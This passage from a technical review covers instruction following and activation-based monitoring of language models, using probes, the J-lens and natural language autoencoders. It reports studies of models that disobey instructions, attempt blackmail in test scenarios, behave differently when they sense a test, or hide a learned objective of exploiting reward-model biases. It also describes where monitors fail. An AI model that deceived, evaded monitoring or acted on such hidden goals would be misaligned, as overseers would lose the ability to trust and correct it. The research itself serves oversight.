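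Most models resisted longer when the answers varied. In a follow-up with three models, sorting questions into "science" and "humanities" gave results like those for fixed phrases, although the model had to read each question. Writing a few sentences on a set topic, unrelated to the question, gave results at least as good as the other varied tasks. The variety of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the model engages with the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that induction heads favour repeating short answers, but they did not look inside the models.

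Models followed the instruction more often when they could reason in writing before answering. With varied answers, reasoning raised the rate from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes 4. Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one, so an overseer who reads the reasoning can still misjudge the outcome.

Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on the instruction's content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat a statement that was true or matched its training, such as "I love being helpful", but only 6% of instructions to repeat the opposite. The exchanges that contradicted each instruction always contained the other statement, so Opus may have kept following the agreeable instruction, refused to imitate the disagreeable answers, or both. Either way, a rule that a model's training already supports is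 probably safer than one that only the prompt supports.

Models were poor at predicting their own behavior. Just before the last question, Camassa and Shiller asked each model whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but mainly because the many models that followed the pattern also predicted that they would. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction in 93% of these trials but predicted that it would in only 14%.

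An instruction can lose its effect after a single ordinary sentence, without a long series of contrary examples. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, this raised the average probability that the model would complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray" with the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59%. When they inserted one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, the model preferred "mouse" again. Without the instruction, inserted sentences had very little effect, so someone who checked only the inserted sentence would have no reason to think it mattered.

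### Who gives the instruction, and when

Developers often try to protect instructions by ranking their sources, so that a system prompt outranks a user's message. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that separating system prompts from user messages did not produce a reliable ranking, even for simple formatting conflicts. A model may also identify a conflict and still follow the lower-ranked instruction. In one example from *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B received five incompatible instructions for retraining a model. It listed all five, including the operator's policy, and then followed the user's latest request.

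A system message can still work very well. Liu and colleagues tested prompts that invited the model to continue harmful material, and the model gave misaligned replies 40–56% of the time. When they added a system message marking the material as untrusted evidence, they observed no misaligned replies in 105 attempts for each combination of subject and prompt. The message changed both the apparent source of the material and the priority of the instructions, so it isn't clear which change prevented the misaligned replies. They also didn't test the message against attacks optimised to defeat it or spread over several turns.

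Many systems give an instruction only at the start of a conversation. Camassa and Shiller's results suggest that this is risky, but each contrary exchange in their design both strengthens the competing pattern and moves the instruction further back, so the results don't separate the two effects. Replacing the contrary exchanges with neutral ones of the same length would isolate the effect of distance. Length may well contribute, since *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models follow instructions less closely as the text gets longer.

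The short-lived task states in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* suggest why a single early instruction might fade. If instructions work in the same way, the model would work out the task again for every reply, from everything in the prompt at that point, rather than enter a lasting "translate into Russian" mode. After 20 exchanges that go against the instruction, it would be only one piece of evidence among many.

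This is an inference, because those experiments used lists of demonstrations, not instructions in long conversations. If it is right, repeating an instruction just before the latest question should help more than making the original longer. A model can still retrieve an early instruction reliably. Llama 3.3 followed fixed-phrase instructions 95% of the time even after 50 contrary exchanges.

In agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, the examples that contradict an instruction may come from the model's own work. The small agents in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tended to repeat a call that had just failed, and adding an instruction did not help across the whole set of tasks. An operator who checks only the system prompt would miss this influence, because the conflicting text appears during the task.

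### What prompts can establish

Prompts are good evidence of what people asked a model to do. A system prompt with an instruction to deceive customers shows the operator's intent, whether or not the model obeys. Filters can catch such explicit requests without having to work out what several passages mean in combination. Complete logs, which must include tool results and the model's own summaries, also let investigators rerun an incident with parts of the text changed, as in the investigation of Claude Mythos 5. But logs record only text, so they would not show a task vector injected into the model's activations, which can override the task demonstrated in the prompt.

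A model may behave harmfully even when its prompt looks harmless. Someone reading the prompt may infer a different rule from the one the model inferred, or the same rule may affect the model's behavior on subjects the prompt never mentions. Models may also disobey explicit instructions. In some simulated reruns, Mythos 5 attacked despite being told not to.

Overseers can reduce these gaps with more demanding tests. They can have several different models read the whole prompt and list every plausible rule, then try queries for which those rules give different answers. Operators can test an instruction in conversations as long and as contrary to it as those in actual use. If none of the readers lists the rule that the overseen model has inferred, these tests may not reveal it, and finding it would require a monitor that reads the model's activations.

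## Reading the inferred task from activations

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which rule it has inferred when the prompt leaves this open, but that evidence is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's activations exist whether or not it writes anything down. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

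A linear probe tests an activation for one task that researchers have chosen in advance. Projecting the activation onto the vocabulary gives a list of words and doesn't require choosing a task first. A second language model can turn the activation into whole sentences. More detailed readings require researchers to assume more about where the content came from.

### Probes for a task chosen in advance

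A linear probe turns its weighted sum of an activation a, with learned weights θ, into a probability:

p = σ(θ · a), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A monitor has to combine the scores from many tokens into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers several methods in Llama 3.3 70B, including the average score, the highest score, the score at the last token and an average with learned weights. The choice matters for inferred tasks because a usable task state may exist only at the colon before an answer. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and an antonym probe gives that colon a score of 6 and every other token a score of −1. The average score is −0.65, which corresponds to a probability of 34%, while the highest score gives 99.8%. But using the highest score would cause a false alarm whenever a single token in a long, harmless prompt happened to score high.

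Some probes need hardly any training. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes one that only compares an activation with the average activation of positive examples, ā₊, and of negative examples, ā₋:

score = cos(a, ā₊) − cos(a, ā₋)

Probes also take little compute to run, since the model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic technique into monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. Developers can name such categories and collect examples of them, but they can't do this for every rule that a prompt might convey. A probe trained on one format may also miss the same relation in another.

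### Projecting an activation onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to get words from an intermediate activation h is to treat it as if it came from the last layer. This is the logit lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final residual stream into a score for every token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. The lens works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier ones it often produces a list of meaningless fragments.

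Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference between layers. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts by estimating how a small change to the activation at layer l and token t would change the final residual stream at that token and every later one:

J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

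The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged over 1,000 short passages of ordinary text. They then apply the resulting matrix before the usual last step:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

For example, suppose activations have only two components, and in the last layer the first favours "light" and the second favours "opposite". For h = (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "light" first. If the later layers on average swap the two components, then J_l h = (1, 3), and the J-lens ranks "opposite" first. Averaging over many prompts makes the J-lens ranking reflect what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, not only its effect in one context.

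In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" vector v_s and the "ant" vector v_a the activation contained. They then exchanged these two amounts, c_s and c_a, and left the rest of the activation unchanged:

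h_new = h + (c_s − c_a)(v_a − v_s)

The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also built vectors for such hidden concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They split each vector into a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. For this kind of reasoning, the model seems to rely mostly on a small part of the activation that corresponds to words.

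By contrast, most function vectors lost much of their effect when Todd and colleagues rebuilt them from their top 100 words. This may be because the rebuilding used the older lens, or because relations are harder to express as words than things like spiders. Rebuilding function vectors from J-lens words would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether the J-lens finds an inferred rule

None of the paper's main experiments tests for the relation behind a list of demonstrations. The lens did show "opposite" when the model had to give the Chinese antonym of "small", but that prompt stated the task. In another experiment, the model saw a record of its choices between A and B and was told whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The lens showed "repeat" or "switch" as appropriate, and swapping the two sets of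 directions reversed the model's choice. But this prompt named both strategies, so the model only had to select one.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never mentioned the language, followed by a question. They swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question.

| What the model had to do | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
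|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for every kind of task, so its presence did not show that the model was using the name. The model evidently had another representation of Spanish that was enough to continue the text.

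A model can also use a property that the lens doesn't show. When the model predicted the next word of a story in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. A model given "go → went, see → saw, buy →" might likewise answer "bought" without any word for the past tense appearing in the lens.

A prompt with demonstrations might behave like the continuation task or like the author question, and it is hard to predict which. The most similar task in the paper is probably analogy completion, because an analogy usually conveys its relation through an example pair. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. After this ablation, Sonnet 4.5 completed analogies much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without it.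 This suggests that Sonnet needs some J-lens content to complete analogies, but not that this content names the relation.

Even a correct list of words may not identify the task. "Hot", "cold" and "opposite" would fit both giving a word's opposite and judging whether two words are opposites. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. It can also only output single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and some of its lists make no sense to people.

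The J++ lens extends the method by improving the average it relies on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy estimates to that average. They group similar activations, fit a separate matrix to each group and mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The new lens finds the hidden steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still outputs a list of tokens.

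In a commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it offers a testable version of their own theory. They also examine where language models and human brains differ, and propose further experiments.

### Natural language autoencoders

Full sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to obtain them, also at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

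1. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description of it, z.
2. The reconstructor takes only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ(z).

The aim of training is to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives the highest reward for those that lead to the most accurate reconstructions. It should receive less for a description that leaves out much of what the activation contains.

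The paper reports accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The paper's NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. In early attempts without this step, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the descriptions'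 ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured information that they knew the text implied, such as a user's gender or occupation. Across five evaluations and three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. As the researchers point out, a language model that read the whole text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they don't show that NLAs are needed.

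Researchers also used NLAs on a more open-ended problem during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was strongly representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples.

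Editing a description can test whether it reflects something the model uses. In one experiment, a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number with that line and always gave an odd one without it. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The behaviour itself was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

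### Unspoken belief in a test

A model may represent that it is being tested even when neither its prompt nor its output mentions a test. Like an inferred task, this representation can depend on many small cues. It matters for oversight because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and had another model read the NLA descriptions of the tokens' activations. They counted a conversation as test-aware if at least one description expressed that belief. By this measure, more than 5% of conversations were test-aware in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, two of 50 conversations counted as test-aware,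 and both were about designing evaluations. According to the website Noqta, the rate was about 26% on a coding benchmark and below 1% in conversations on Claude.ai.

Nobody can check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. Pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the measure in the expected direction in all six evaluations. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it the same in all 11 cases, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

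The percentages still don't measure how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test. If descriptions express the belief at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 tokens has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. If the method wrongly flags only one token in 1,000, it will flag about 5% of conversations. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly stated. Those statements took up only a small part of the long responses, and even the descriptions of tokens near them did not express awareness.

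Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In a similar blackmail scenario, they removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Awareness of the test seems to have prevented some blackmail, although the model did not attempt blackmail in most runs even without it.

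### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models.

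Agents with an NLA sometimes discovered this without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. Noqta reports a success rate of 12–15%, compared with less than 3% for baseline methods. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found an NLA description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA mainly helped agents explain odd behaviours rather than find more of them. It did not help agents that could search only the text containing the invented documents, because a simple search found the documents almost at once.

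The explanation might have come partly from the verbaliser instead of the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the suspect model, so it had been trained on the same documents and might have recognised the chocolate as one of the biases itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the copy had this implicit knowledge and that verbalisers in general could add their own inferences. The J-lens, which has no trained verbaliser, found "reward" and "bias" in a model with the same kind of hidden objective, even on unrelated prompts, but found neither word in a comparison model without the objective. This makes it more likely that the information was in the activations.

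The result also depended on the layer. The output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while the output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. When a task must be inferred, a monitor that reads the wrong layer might similarly describe the words in the prompt but miss the relation between them.

### Invented details and missing information

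NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only statements about the text, so statements about the model's reasoning may be either more or less reliable than these.

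A verbaliser could also reconstruct the prompt from an activation and describe that, in which case an overseer would learn nothing from its output that isn't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this objection, known as text inversion, with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same base model, each with a different secret word, processed identical text. The verbaliser's descriptions differed between the three, which reconstructing the text can't explain. But the test doesn't show how much of an ordinary description comes from the text.

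Descriptions can also omit information that the activation contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs, the logit lens and activation oracles (models fine-tuned to answer questions about activations) on the same activations. A linear probe could detect information about a hint, but none of the three methods turned it into text that a monitor could use. So if a description doesn't mention a task, an overseer can't conclude that the model hasn't inferred one.

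Descriptions of activations may be especially likely to omit relations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) combined activations as in the analogy "king − man + woman". The descriptions mostly named the target, which would be "queen" here, and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A monitor with the same tendency might report "light" for "dark →" but not that the model was giving opposites.

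NLAs also take far more compute to run than probes or the J-lens. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and investigators have to choose which positions to read.

### Reading the text or the activations on the same cases

Everything a prompt tells the model about a task is in its text, so reading activations has to offer something that reading the prompt does not. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared activation probes with language models that judged the text, using the safety dataset WildGuard. The probes outperformed GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9, compared with 88.2 for a probe with 1.4 million. The researchers describe the comparison as preliminary. Much stronger text monitors now exist, and the probes had presumably trained on similar examples.

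*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to an unstated task. The researchers took English essays by writers with nine native languages and asked Qwen3 8B to identify properties such as the writer's native language. The model received either the essay or NLA descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations from its reading of the essay. Its answers were more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The model's activations therefore contained information that it failed to report when given the text, but a more capable reader might have found the same information in the essays.

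*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison for agents, between monitors that use only visible text, only activations or both. In two of its settings, the text monitor includes forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so activations have to add information beyond a fairly strong reading of the text. A similar comparison for inferred tasks would use prompts that fit several rules.

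An overseer could also ask the model which rule it inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this in their tests of awareness. The question may prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not reached before, and a deceptive model may lie. A verbaliser receives only one activation, so it may be less able to draw new conclusions from the whole text, but it can still draw some.

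### Whether the evidence covers frontier models

The main published results on task and function vectors come from open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Most of these models are much smaller than the largest, and many date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers outside the major companies need open models to read and change the activations.

Anthropic has tested the J-lens and NLAs on much more capable models, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But in the main experiments of these two papers, the researchers did not extract a vector from demonstrations and inject it into a zero-shot prompt. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier researchers found task and function vectors at depths similar to those of the attention heads that spread J-lens content between tokens, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know whether smaller models have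 an equally rich set of J-lens representations.

Researchers could connect the two lines of research by giving a large model the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Australia →" and reading the activation at the final arrow with the J-lens or an NLA. If the reading included capitals, they could replace capitals with largest cities in the reading and convert the change back into an activation. If the model's answer then changed from "Canberra" to "Sydney", this would show that the reading had identified a rule the model was using.
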